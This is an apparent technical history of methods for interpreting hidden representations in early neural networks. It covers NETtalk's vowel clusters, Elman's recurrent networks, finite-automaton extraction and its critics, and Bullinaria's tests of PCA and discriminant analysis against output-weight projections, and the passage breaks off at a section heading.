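Rosenberg measured the similarity of two averaged patterns by their correlation, r, and used 1 − r as the distance. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a pattern. The vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) are 0.37 apart by Euclidean distance, but their correlation is 1, so the distance between them is 0 by his measure. He merged clusters by average linkage, which he called the centroid method, and got similar results with complete linkage.

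Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions on the consonant side. The vowels then split into those made with the tongue towards the front of the mouth, as in "Pete" and "bet", and those made further back, as in "boat" and "lute". Lower branches divided them by tongue height. The consonants grouped around letters and followed articulation only weakly. One group held the opening sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which English can spell with a "t" (as in "nation" for the "sh" sound).

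This is the reverse of the first study, where vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. The two studies differ in their output codes, training words, distance measures and merging rules, and in what the researchers averaged. The difference in averaging may matter most for the vowels, because averaging by phoneme combines all the spellings of a sound into one vector, so the tree can't separate them. Only the top split appeared in both studies despite these differences, which makes it much more reliable than anything below it.

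Rosenberg checked the vowels with factor analysis, which rotates principal components to make each one easier to interpret. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variance, and he interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness. He then fitted the factors to standard values for tongue position from linguistics textbooks. The correlation was 0.96 for both place (front to back) and height, well above the roughly 0.6 expected by chance when fitting three factors to only ten vowels.

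He also checked whether the network's errors matched the tree. If two vowels have similar hidden patterns, the output layer should be more likely to mistake one for the other. The errors came from cases he had excluded from the averages, so they had not shaped the tree. The network tended to mistake vowels for other vowels and consonants for other consonants, and the vowel errors formed rough groups of front, back and "not-high" sounds.

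But the evidence from errors was weak because the network confused few phonemes. Fitting the pattern of errors to the textbook values gave correlations of 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height. Rosenberg reported that the tests "narrowly failed" to reach significance. The F statistics were 3.92 and 3.35, and with so few vowels, significance at the 5% level required a value above 5.19.

### The vowel map in English spelling

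The network seemed to have learned something about the human mouth from text alone. Rosenberg wrote in his abstract that it "appears to construct an articulatory model" of the vowels. He then looked for the source of this structure by analysing the dictionary without the network, and found much of it there.

For each of the ten vowels, he counted how often English spells it with each letter. Six of them show the pattern:

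| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lute" | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| "book" | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| "father" | 32.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "bought" | 42.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Pete" | 0.0% | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| "bit" | 2.1% | 17.9% | 76.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

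The vowels of "lute" and "book" are both high back vowels, and English spells each with "o" and "u" about equally often. The vowels of "father" and "bought" are both low back vowels, spelled with "a" and "o". As vectors, the rows for "lute" and "book" are 5.7 percentage points apart and those for "father" and "bought" are 13.5 apart, but those for "lute" and "bought" are 67 apart. Clustering the rows would therefore pair the back vowels that have similar tongue positions.

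Similar spelling is enough to produce similar hidden patterns. Let P(l|p) be the share of cases in which phoneme p has the letter l in the middle of the window. Only one unit for the middle letter is on at a time, so the average total input to hidden unit j for phoneme p is

x̄_j(p) = Σ_l P(l|p) w_jl + c_j(p) + b_j

where w_jl is the weight from the middle letter l, c_j(p) is the average contribution of the six neighbouring letters, and b_j is the bias. If two phonemes have the same spellings in the same proportions, the first term is identical for both, whatever the weights are. The averages will then be similar in every hidden unit unless the neighbouring letters make a difference. The sigmoid distorts this relationship, because averaging activations is not the same as averaging totals, but even a network with random weights would tend to show some of the vowel map. Rosenberg did not publish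 a tree for an untrained network, so it is hard to know how much the training added.

This weakens the claim that the network constructed an articulatory model, though not equally for both parts of the claim. Rosenberg repeated the factor analysis on the spelling percentages and fitted the results to the textbook values. For place, the correlation was 0.95, close to the 0.96 from the hidden units. The hidden layer could have got its front-to-back arrangement just by keeping similar spellings close together. This explanation also fits the consonants, which grouped by letter, so it accounts for both halves of the tree without supposing that the network treated vowels differently.

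Height is harder to attribute to spelling, which predicted it with a correlation of only 0.79, which was not significant, against 0.96 for the hidden units. Rosenberg suggested that height depends on several letters at once, and the hidden layer received all seven. If so, the network did combine information that no single letter provides, and "construct" would be a fair word for what it did with height. The comparison still rests on only ten vowels. Rosenberg proposed testing the idea with a network that receives one letter at a time, which should learn height less easily than place, but he did not report running that experiment.

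## 1988 to 1999: paths through the hidden space of recurrent networks

NETtalk needed seven letters at once because it kept no record of earlier inputs. Such a window has a fixed length, and the same pattern in a different position counts as a different input. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) instead gave a network one item at a time, along with a copy of its previous hidden activity. The same word then produces a different activation vector in each context, and a sentence becomes a path through activation space. Researchers spent the next decade drawing these paths, grouping the points along them, and trying to find the rule by which a network moves from one point to the next.

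### The simple recurrent network

Elman's network has the usual input, hidden and output layers, plus one context unit for each hidden unit. After every step, the context units take on the values of the hidden units. At the next step they feed back into the hidden layer together with the new input:

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

y_t = σ(V h_t + c)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden activation vector and y_t is the output. W, U and V are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. In this design, called the simple recurrent network, training changes the weights but not the copying of hidden activations from one step to the next.

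Elman trained it to predict the next item in a sequence. The task needs no labels, because the sequence itself supplies the right answer one step later. The answer is often unpredictable, so the network does best to output probabilities. Suppose a word follows a certain context with probability p, and its output unit has the value y. The expected squared error is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²

which is smallest when y = p. To judge a network, Elman therefore compared its outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words.

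His smallest example was a stream of bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it. After 600 passes through 3,000 bits, a network with two hidden units made smaller errors on every third bit, the only predictable ones. One hidden unit was highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. In the hand-set exclusive-or network, the hidden units instead signalled "at least one input is on" and "both are on", so presenting the bits in sequence changed the hidden code as well as the task.

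The training method also affects what the hidden layer retains. Activation can pass forward through the context units indefinitely, but Elman's method sends the error back only one step, to the context units. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to repeat a random stream of bits after a delay. With Elman's method, the networks learned only short delays, and even those required a relatively large number of hidden units. Sending the error back through five steps worked much better. A network trained with Elman's method retains an early input for later use much more easily if that input also helps to predict the items in between.

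### Nouns and verbs from word order

For his best-known experiment, Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled in templates such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. He joined the sentences end to end without punctuation to make a stream of about 27,500 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about meaning or part of speech. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times. By the end, the average cosine of the angle between its output and the true list of next-word probabilities was 0.916, where 1 would mean the two pointed in the same direction.

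Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden activation vector for every word. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages into a tree. Its two main branches were verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they needed a direct object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food formed separate groups.

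Tony Plate, another researcher, warned Elman that averaging might produce such a tree without any learning, much as similar spellings could have produced part of NETtalk's vowel map. Leaving aside the sigmoid, the average input to the hidden layer for word p is

x̄(p) = w_p + U m_p + b

where w_p is the list of weights from the word's own input unit and m_p is the average hidden vector just before the word appears. Two nouns that appear in the same positions after the same words have the same m_p, so words with similar uses would tend to end up slightly closer together even before training.

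Plate recommended clustering the individual vectors rather than their averages, to check that each word's vectors were closer to one another than to those of other words. Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,500 vectors, and none appeared in another word's branch. This was a useful check on the averages, but an untrained network might well have passed it too, because all the vectors for one word share the same w_p and will stay together as long as the input weights affect them more than the context does.

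In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland examined an untrained network, though on a much simpler task with sequences of letters. Before training, its hidden vectors already formed a cluster for each letter, subdivided by the letters that came before. After 100 passes through the training set, the vectors were clustered by which letters could come next, and the subdivisions had almost disappeared. The subdivisions returned later in training, when the network began to use them. Some of the structure in a recurrent network's tree therefore comes from the wiring, but in this case the network learned to group by similar predictions. Elman did not report a tree for an untrained version of his word network.

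Elman reported a test in which a new word, "zog", replaced "man" in a fresh set of sentences. The weights were still frozen, yet "zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Elman compared this to a person guessing an unfamiliar word's meaning from the words around it. But the network had no trained weights for "zog", so its position can only have come from the preceding activity, the term U m_p in the equation. The test therefore shows how strongly context determines a word's position, but not how much of that effect depends on training.

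### Clusters in the text itself

Chater and Conkey repeated the word experiment with 150 hidden units and asked where the clusters came from. They grouped the hidden vectors in three ways: by the current word, as Elman had; by the next word, which the network was trained to predict; and by the change in hidden activity that each word caused. Their tree for the current word was worse than Elman's and separated nouns from verbs poorly. The other two methods gave much better groups, which matched the grammar well.

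Chater and Conkey then analysed the text without the network. For each word, they counted how often every other word came next, and clustered the resulting lists of probabilities. The resulting tree closely resembled the network's tree for the current word. They also tested text-based counterparts of the two better measures, based on the preceding words and on the change in next-word probabilities, and got similar results. They concluded that the hidden patterns reflect "quite directly" the statistical structure of the sequences.

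Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, took this further. He argued that cluster trees were mainly evidence about the network's training text. He drew on work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had found similar word classes in ordinary English by simply counting neighbouring words in messages from electronic discussion groups. His argument challenged philosophers' hope that the trees would connect the numbers inside a network with the symbols and categories people use to describe thought.

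Elman could have accepted the statistical finding. He wrote in his own paper that the network had to learn any classes from which words occur together, because the input had no other information about them. That the information came from the text doesn't contradict the claim that the network extracted it. The network also had to find the relevant statistic through training, whereas Chater and Conkey chose which counts to make after they knew what they were looking for. And if the network's outputs approach the next-word probabilities, its hidden vectors have to carry the information behind those probabilities, so a successful network should produce a close match with the text.

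The defence supports the claim that the network learned word classes, but not the claim that the tree shows how. Quite different mechanisms could produce the same probabilities and much the same tree. The next-word counts also use only the current word, so a network with no memory could reproduce them. Elman's tree of averages is therefore weak evidence about the context units, the new part of his design.

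The separate vectors that Elman averaged are better evidence of memory. The vectors for "boy" at the start of a sentence tended to group together, and so did those for "boy" at the end, arranged partly by the words before them. The vectors for "girl" were arranged the same way. To test whether the network could use such differences, he needed sentences in which the current word was not enough to predict the next one.

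### Sentences as paths

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", despite the singular noun and verb between them. The network also has to track objects. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here "boys" is already the object, so the next word should be a verb.

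The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of about two dozen words. In early attempts, it failed to learn when training included complex sentences from the start, so Elman trained it in four phases, each with five passes through a set of 10,000 sentences. The first set had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences with them then rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. On new sentences, the average cosine between the network's outputs and the correct probabilities was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys".

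Elman moved beyond clustering because a tree shows the activation space only indirectly and loses the order in which the states occur. To see the path itself, he applied PCA to the hidden vectors from the training set. He then ran individual sentences through the frozen network and plotted the hidden state's position along selected components after each word.

One plot compared these two sentences along the second component:

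- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The paths separated at the first noun and stayed apart through the relative clause. They came together at the main verb, after which it no longer mattered whether the first noun was singular or plural. A plot of components 1 and 3 separated subject nouns from object nouns, and put the three kinds of verb (object required, optional or impossible) in different places. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs.

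Components 1 and 11 showed how deeply clauses were embedded. In "boy chases boy", the path started at the lower left for the subject, moved up and left for the verb, and then moved towards the upper middle for the object. A relative clause repeated roughly the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and a clause inside that one was shifted again. The pattern became less reliable after about three levels, especially in sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", in which the network must return to an unfinished outer clause.

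Elman looked at the paths along various components and picked those that showed a grammatical difference. The 70 components give 2,415 possible pairs to plot, and the eleventh accounts for less of the variance than ten others. A search through that many views can turn up a neat pattern by chance, especially when each plot has only a few sentences. He had some protection against this because the components came from the training set, several of the plotted sentences were new, and he reported the same embedding pattern for all sentences with the same grammatical form. But he did not count how often a component classified new sentences correctly.

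The network's predictions help to show how much of the plot to believe. Both sentences above contain the words "who boys chase", so the network receives the same input at the fourth word. If it predicts "chases" next in one case and "chase" in the other, the difference must come from the context units. The hidden layer must therefore encode whether the first noun is singular or plural, regardless of any plot. The further claim based on the plot is that this information lies mainly along component 2.

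Elman did not report a causal test of that claim, such as fixing component 2 at its mean through the relative clause and counting the agreement errors. When one relative clause followed another at the end of a sentence, their paths were also in different parts of the hidden space, although the network could have treated both clauses identically.

### Clusters as the states of a machine

Elman wrote the grammar for his sentences himself, but its rules allow clauses inside clauses without limit, so no fixed list of states can describe it completely. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, used a simpler artificial grammar that a finite automaton can follow exactly. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as each symbol arrives. They took the grammar from Arthur Reber's experiments on human learning:

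| State | Possible letters and next states |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

Every letter appears twice and leads to a different state each time, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one.

They trained a network with three hidden units on 60,000 strings. A letter counted as predicted if its output unit's activation was above 0.3. In one test, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings. In another, it correctly classified 130,000 strings, most of them ungrammatical. It also followed strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string was longer than 30.

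With only three hidden units, its path can simply be printed. These are the first steps for the string TXXVV:

| Letter | Hidden activations | Main predictions | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 | 0 |
| T | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 | 1 |
| X | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 | 3 |
| X | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 | 2 |

The two X's are the same input but lead to different hidden vectors and different predictions. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the vectors from many strings, the groups matched the states of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. In some runs, training merged states 1 and 3 because both allow the same two letters next, and the resulting networks could not tell the first X from the second.

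This close match between clusters and states was an exception. A network with 15 hidden units also behaved perfectly, but only states 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The vectors for states 1, 2 and 3 were split according to the letter that had led to the state. The extra units had room for information that the task did not require. Two networks can therefore implement the same automaton even if only one has a cluster tree that resembles it.

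Differences within a cluster can also matter. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on strings of up to eight letters, so the correct prediction sometimes depended on the length so far. After TSSXXV, the network gave P and V activations of 0.54 and 0.48. After TSSSXXV, where P would make the string too long, it gave them 0.02 and 0.97. The grammar is in state 4 both times, and the strings differ only by one extra S, five letters earlier. The name "graded state machines" refers to the network's ability to treat two situations as similar while preserving small differences between them.

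Other researchers turned clusters into automata directly. Giles and colleagues, and separately Watrous and Kuhn, extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks in 1992. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden vectors.
2. Divide the activation space into regions, using clusters or a grid.
3. Treat each region as a state, and note which region the network enters after each symbol.
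4. Merge states that behave identically, and compare the resulting machine with the network on new strings.

A network with one hidden unit shows the procedure at its best. Suppose the unit starts at 0 and follows the rule

h_t = σ(10h_{t−1} + 10x_t − 5)

where each input x_t is 0 or 1. The activation stays below 0.05 until the first 1 arrives, then jumps above 0.95 and remains there. Two regions give a two-state automaton that remembers whether the string has contained a 1.

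An extracted automaton goes further than a tree because it predicts what the network will do with any string, and a single wrong prediction refutes it. Researchers have continued to improve the method. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) reported faithful automata for networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages. Their results improved with more extraction data.

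### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that these methods can return a finite-state machine that is an illusion. *Fool's Gold* names Giles, Watrous and Kuhn, and Cleeremans and colleagues among its targets, and it gives discrete measurement and sensitivity to initial conditions as the two conditions under which the problem arises.

Discrete measurement records only which region a value falls into. If a hidden value starts at 1 and halves at every step, it goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on. An observer who labels values above 0.3 "high" and the rest "low" sees two highs followed by lows, and needs a three-state automaton to reproduce that record. With a threshold of 0.1, the observer sees four highs followed by lows and needs five states. The system is the same in both cases, so the number of states depends on the observer's choice of threshold.

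Sensitivity to initial conditions means that small differences grow. Suppose a value doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part whenever it reaches 1 or more. Two values that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are in the same half of the range as each other at each of the first six steps. At the seventh they are 0.400 and 0.528, in different halves. An automaton that treats each half as one state cannot predict when this will happen. Smaller regions only postpone the failure, because halving their width gains one more step.

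The objection doesn't apply to every extracted automaton. In the one-unit network above, an input of 0 moves every value in the region from 0 to 0.2 to between 0.006 and 0.048, and every value in the region from 0.8 to 1 to between 0.95 and 0.994. An input of 1 moves every value in either region to above 0.99. Values therefore always land in the region the automaton requires, and small differences between them shrink. This proves that the automaton is correct for strings of any length.

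The proof uses the network's weights, whereas the extraction procedure uses only recorded activations. Agreement on thousands of test strings is still good evidence about strings of similar length, and the tests on the Reber grammar included very long ones. Such agreement can't rule out a small difference that grows until it changes the answer to a longer string. Kolen's argument is strongest when nobody has checked how the network moves points within each region.

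### A network that counts

No finite automaton can recognise exactly those strings that contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb or aaabbb. Because it has a limited number of states, it must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, say n and m. If n b's follow, it will give the same answer in both cases, although only the string with n a's is correct. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, explain that recurrent networks can represent an automaton's states as regions of activation space, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise.

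Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, showed that networks could learn to count symbols through the paths their hidden activations follow. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed the mechanism with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a rule moves points around a space. For each input symbol, the analyst finds fixed points, where the activations would stay the same if that symbol kept arriving, and works out how quickly nearby points approach them or move away. The analyst calculates both from the network's equation, so the result doesn't depend on where someone draws cluster boundaries.

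The network learned to count up during the a's and down during the b's. A single value h is enough to show the principle. It starts at 1, halves with each a and doubles with each b:

| Input | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

When h rises above 0.75 again, the numbers of a's and b's match and the string should end. h acts as a counter, although no part of the system has separate states for one, two and three. The hidden units in the trained networks oscillated as they counted, so their paths were more complicated than this one.

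Each a halves h, moving it towards 0, and each b doubles h, moving it away from 0. The two rates have to cancel. If each b multiplied h by 1.9 instead of 2, then after n a's and n b's h would be 0.95^n. That is 0.774 for n = 5 but only 0.735 for n = 6, so the system would fail to signal the end of any string with more than five a's. A picture of the path for aaabbb would look almost the same with either multiplier. An experimenter can use the rates to predict which strings the network will get wrong, then test the prediction by presenting longer strings.

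This mechanism depends on sensitivity to small differences, one of Kolen's two reasons for distrusting extracted automata. After nine a's, h is about 0.002, and after ten it is about 0.001. An observer would probably put both values in the same cluster, but each b doubles the gap between them until it determines when the string ends. The doubling also magnifies errors, so a physical or simulated network with limited precision can count only up to a limit. *Watching the Transients* (Rodriguez and Elman, 1999) therefore described the simple recurrent network as a limited counter.

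The method also worked for a slightly harder task. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, trained a network on a simple palindrome language and found that it could copy and store its counts as well as change them. Training did not always find such a solution, and a network that had learned to count could lose the ability if training continued.

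## 1989 to 1997: tests that showed where the pictures mislead

A tree that separates vowels from consonants looks right because readers already know that the two differ, so its appearance is weak evidence that it describes the network's calculation. A stricter test compares the picture with the network's answer for each item. *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* (Bullinaria, 1997) applied this test to several methods, using a network that pronounced all of its training words correctly, so if a plot placed one of those words with the wrong sound, the mistake was in the plot.

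### Three pictures of one reading network

The network, a descendant of NETtalk, read English words through a 13-letter window and had 300 hidden units. Its output layer had two sets of 38 units, each with one unit per phoneme, because a single letter can stand for two sounds, like the "x" in "box". Bullinaria trained it on 2,998 one-syllable words, many of them irregular. It learned them all and correctly pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up words. About 30 hidden units would have been enough to learn the training words, but he used ten times as many because he wanted to simulate brain damage, which required a network that could lose any one unit with little effect.

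The training words produced 12,744 hidden vectors, one for each letter of each word. Bullinaria first averaged the vectors for each of the 65 main letter-sound pairings, then clustered the averages. The resulting tree was mostly sensible, with separate groups for vowels, consonants and silent letters, although the "k" sound of the letter "k" ended up among the silent letters.

He then clustered 72 individual cases of the letter "i". The tree had one main branch for the long vowel of "gibe" and another for the short vowel of "tint", but "give" was on the branch with "gibe", and "pint" was on the branch with "tint". Words ending in "-ind", which have the long vowel, were also on the wrong branch. The tree reflected the spelling rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but did not show the exceptions, although the network had learned them.

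The distances gave little support for any grouping. The average distance between two of the 72 cases was 3.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so most pairs were about equally far apart. Averaging caused a further problem for the letter "o", because the averages appeared to be closer to one another than to the words they summarised. Exception words still fell into the wrong clusters when Bullinaria trained a network with only 30 hidden units, so spare units were not the main problem.

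PCA had similar problems. The first two components of the averages separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but again put many exception words in the wrong place. The first three components of the full training set accounted for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot would leave out about three quarters of it. The shares in the 30-unit network were only slightly better, at 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%.

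Bullinaria also tried multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page so that the ranking of the distances between them matches the ranking in the full space as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation between distances on the page and in the full space was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for a plot of the first two components. Exception words tended to move to the edges of clusters but remained a problem, and the match worsened with more points.

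### High variance without use

None of these three methods takes account of the weights that lead out of the hidden layer. That is how, in the exclusive-or network, the first principal component could hold two thirds of the variance and have no effect on the output. A made-up network with two hidden units gives a more extreme case. Unit a is 0 or 1, unit b is 0.4 or 0.6, the two vary independently, and

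output = σ(50(b − 0.5))

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9933 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9933 |

The variance of a is 0.25 and that of b is 0.01. The first principal component is therefore a alone, which accounts for 96% of the variance (0.25/0.26), but the output does not depend on a.

Clustering goes wrong in the same way. Points that differ only in b are 0.2 apart, while points that differ only in a are 1 apart, so the tree first joins points with opposite outputs. The same may have happened with "give" and "gibe". They differ in one letter, so much of their hidden activity is probably alike. The part that gives them different vowels can be a small share of the activity and still determine the vowel if the outgoing weights are large enough in that direction.

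Rescaling the two units to equal variance doesn't help, because each unit then has half the variance and the plot still doesn't show which one matters. No analysis of these activations alone could show that, because a second network with the output σ(50(a − 0.5)) would have the same four hidden points, components and tree, but its output would depend only on a.

### Groups that do not exist

If the directions of largest variance can be irrelevant, an obvious alternative is to look for a direction that separates the groups of interest. Discriminant analysis does this and, unlike PCA, uses labels, such as the vowel each point represents.

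The method projects every point onto a line and divides the total variance along that line, S, into the variance within the groups, W, and the variance between them, B:

S = W + B

It then finds the direction with the largest ratio B/S. Suppose one group's points fall at 0 and 2 on the line, and the other's at 2 and 4. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 8, and the difference between the group means accounts for 4 of that, so B/S is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that each group's points all fall on one spot, with a different spot for each group.

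Bullinaria applied the method to the long and short sounds of "i". With 160 points, B/S was 1.0000, an apparently perfect result. He then assigned the points to two groups at random and ran the analysis again. B/S was still 1.0000, so the method had found a direction that perfectly separated two meaningless groups.

Simple algebra explains this. To put every long vowel at 1 on the line and every short vowel at 0, the direction v and a constant c have to satisfy one equation for each point p:

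v · h_p + c = t_p

Here h_p is the hidden vector and t_p is 1 or 0. The unknowns are the 300 numbers in v, plus c, so there are 160 equations in 301 unknowns. Unless the points are arranged in some special way, these equations have an exact solution for any choice of labels, so a perfect score was guaranteed regardless of the vowels.

With all 511 relevant points from the training words (239 long vowels and 272 short ones), there were more equations than unknowns. B/S was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. The second figure is close to what chance alone predicts. Once their mean is subtracted, n labels can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and a weighted sum of d units can reproduce d of them. The best B/S for random groups is therefore on average

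d / (n − 1) = 300/510 = 0.59

The gap between 0.98 and 0.61 is good evidence that the hidden layer contained information about the vowel, but it does not show that the network used that direction. When Bullinaria tried the direction on words and made-up words outside the training set, it did not classify them properly even when the network did.

He then generated 14,766 words and made-up words to define the direction more precisely. B/S fell to 0.83 and the groups overlapped heavily, with 2,454 long vowels and 3,828 short ones in the shared region. This is partly because discriminant analysis penalises a direction for spread within a group, whereas reducing that spread does little to lower the training error. An output unit with a total input of 10 has an activation of 0.99995, and raising the total to 40 barely changes it. Two words can therefore be far apart along the direction that the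 output depends on and still give the same answer.

Bullinaria tried to correct the direction by using gradient descent to adjust it until it classified all 14,766 points correctly, which gave a B/S of 0.73. But the words close to the dividing line were mostly not the ones for which the network's output was ambiguous, so even this direction was a poor guide to how the network calculated its output. He also reported that the same procedure could find a direction that separated randomly assigned groups, with a B/S of 0.49.

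### Counting the possible splits

Cover's theorem about hyperplanes gives a partial answer to how many points a researcher needs before a separating direction is meaningful. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for hyperplanes that pass through the origin. Allowing a threshold, as discriminant analysis does, is equivalent to adding one dimension.

Take n points in d dimensions and suppose they are in general position, so that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Let C(n, d) be the number of ways in which a hyperplane can divide them into two labelled groups. Now add another point. If some hyperplane that makes a given split can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, so the old split gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a fixed point uses up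 one dimension, so the number of splits that double is C(n, d − 1), and

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

Starting from a single point, which can be in either group, repeated use of this rule gives

C(n, d) = 2 Σ_i (n−1 choose i), for i from 0 to d

When n is at most d + 1, the sum contains every term of the binomial expansion, so C(n, d) equals 2^n and hyperplanes can make every possible split. With four points on a plane, the formula gives 14 of the 16 possible splits. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing splits are exclusive-or and its reverse.

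Dividing by 2^n gives the share of all splits that a hyperplane can make, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 511 points and 300 hidden units, this is the probability of at most 300 heads in 510 tosses, which is almost 1 because the expected number is 255. For 14,766 points, it is the probability of at most 300 heads in 14,765 tosses.

| Hidden units | Points | Share of splits a hyperplane can make | Average best B/S for random groups |
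|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 160 | all | 1 |
| 300 | 511 | over 99.99% | 0.59 |
| 300 | 14,766 | practically none | 0.02 |
| 30 | 511 | practically none | 0.06 |

Bullinaria's chapter does not make clear which points he used when gradient descent separated random groups, but the table helps to settle this. The wording could refer to all 14,766, but the count makes that implausible if the points were anywhere near general position. The reported B/S of 0.49 is also evidence against it, because the best direction would reach only 0.02 on average for so many points. A value of 0.49 is possible with 511 points, where discriminant analysis reached 0.61, so he most likely separated random groups in the smaller set.

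Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, summarised the count of possible splits as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. With that many patterns, a linear threshold can make half of all two-way splits. A direction with a threshold in a 300-unit layer has 301 adjustable numbers, so its capacity is about 600 points. Bullinaria's 511 points were below that capacity.

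Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the existing points correctly but put the new one on different sides. For random splits that a hyperplane can make, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d − 1)/C(n, d). With 511 points in 300 dimensions this is over 99.99%, so the existing points almost never determine which side a new one belongs on. With 14,766 points it is about 2%. These figures don't apply directly to Bullinaria's words, because Cover's calculation ignores any bunching of points by category and the vowels were certainly bunched to some degree. But they show how a direction can fit 511 points well and still fail on new ones.

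In the 30-unit network, as the count suggests, gradient descent could still separate the real vowel groups, with a B/S of 0.69, but could no longer separate random ones. Bullinaria therefore recommended random groups as a rough check on any direction found from hidden activations. The control tasks used with probes decades later rely on the same idea. The check takes little compute and catches directions that separate groups only because the network has spare dimensions. Passing it shows that the activations contain the information, but the output may not depend on that information.

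### Projecting onto the output weights

Bullinaria's remedy was to stop searching for directions and use the ones that the network already had. The incoming weights of each output unit define a direction in activation space. The position of a point along it, measured from the unit's threshold θ_j, is

z_j = Σ_i w_ji h_i − θ_j

This is the total input to output unit j, which is positive when the unit's activation is above 0.5. The network had one such direction for each of 38 phonemes, and these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 84 degrees between them.

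Bullinaria plotted z for the long "i" against z for the short "i". All the words with a long vowel, including "pint", were in one quadrant, and all those with a short vowel, including "give", were in another. The words closest to the border were mostly exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind".

The plot also allowed a direct comparison with discriminant analysis. The plot's diagonal is the direction the network uses to distinguish the two vowels. In the 300-unit network, this direction was 113 degrees from the one found by discriminant analysis and 63 degrees from the one adjusted by gradient descent, where 0 degrees would be perfect agreement. A direction could therefore classify 14,766 points without error and still be far from the one the output units used. In the 30-unit network, the angles were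 only 24 and 3 degrees.

Bullinaria then compared the words' positions in the plot with how long people take to read them aloud. In one model of reaction times, the output for a word builds up at a rate proportional to z, so words close to the border should take longest. The plot therefore implies that rare exception words will be slower than rare regular words, and that this difference will disappear for common words. He reported broad agreement with experiments. This supports the network as a model of reading more than it supports the plot, because he could have read z directly from the output units.

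The plot places every word correctly because it shows the network's outputs just before the final sigmoid, but it explains only that last step. It shows that the hidden layer has moved "give" to the correct side of the border, but not which letters caused the move or which hidden units contributed to it. The method also needs a simple output code, such as one unit per phoneme, which gives each sound one direction. The original NETtalk represented each phoneme as a pattern over many articulatory features, so no single weight vector stood for a vowel. In a network with several hidden layers, the method provides directions only for the last one, because the output weights connect only to that layer.

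### Damage

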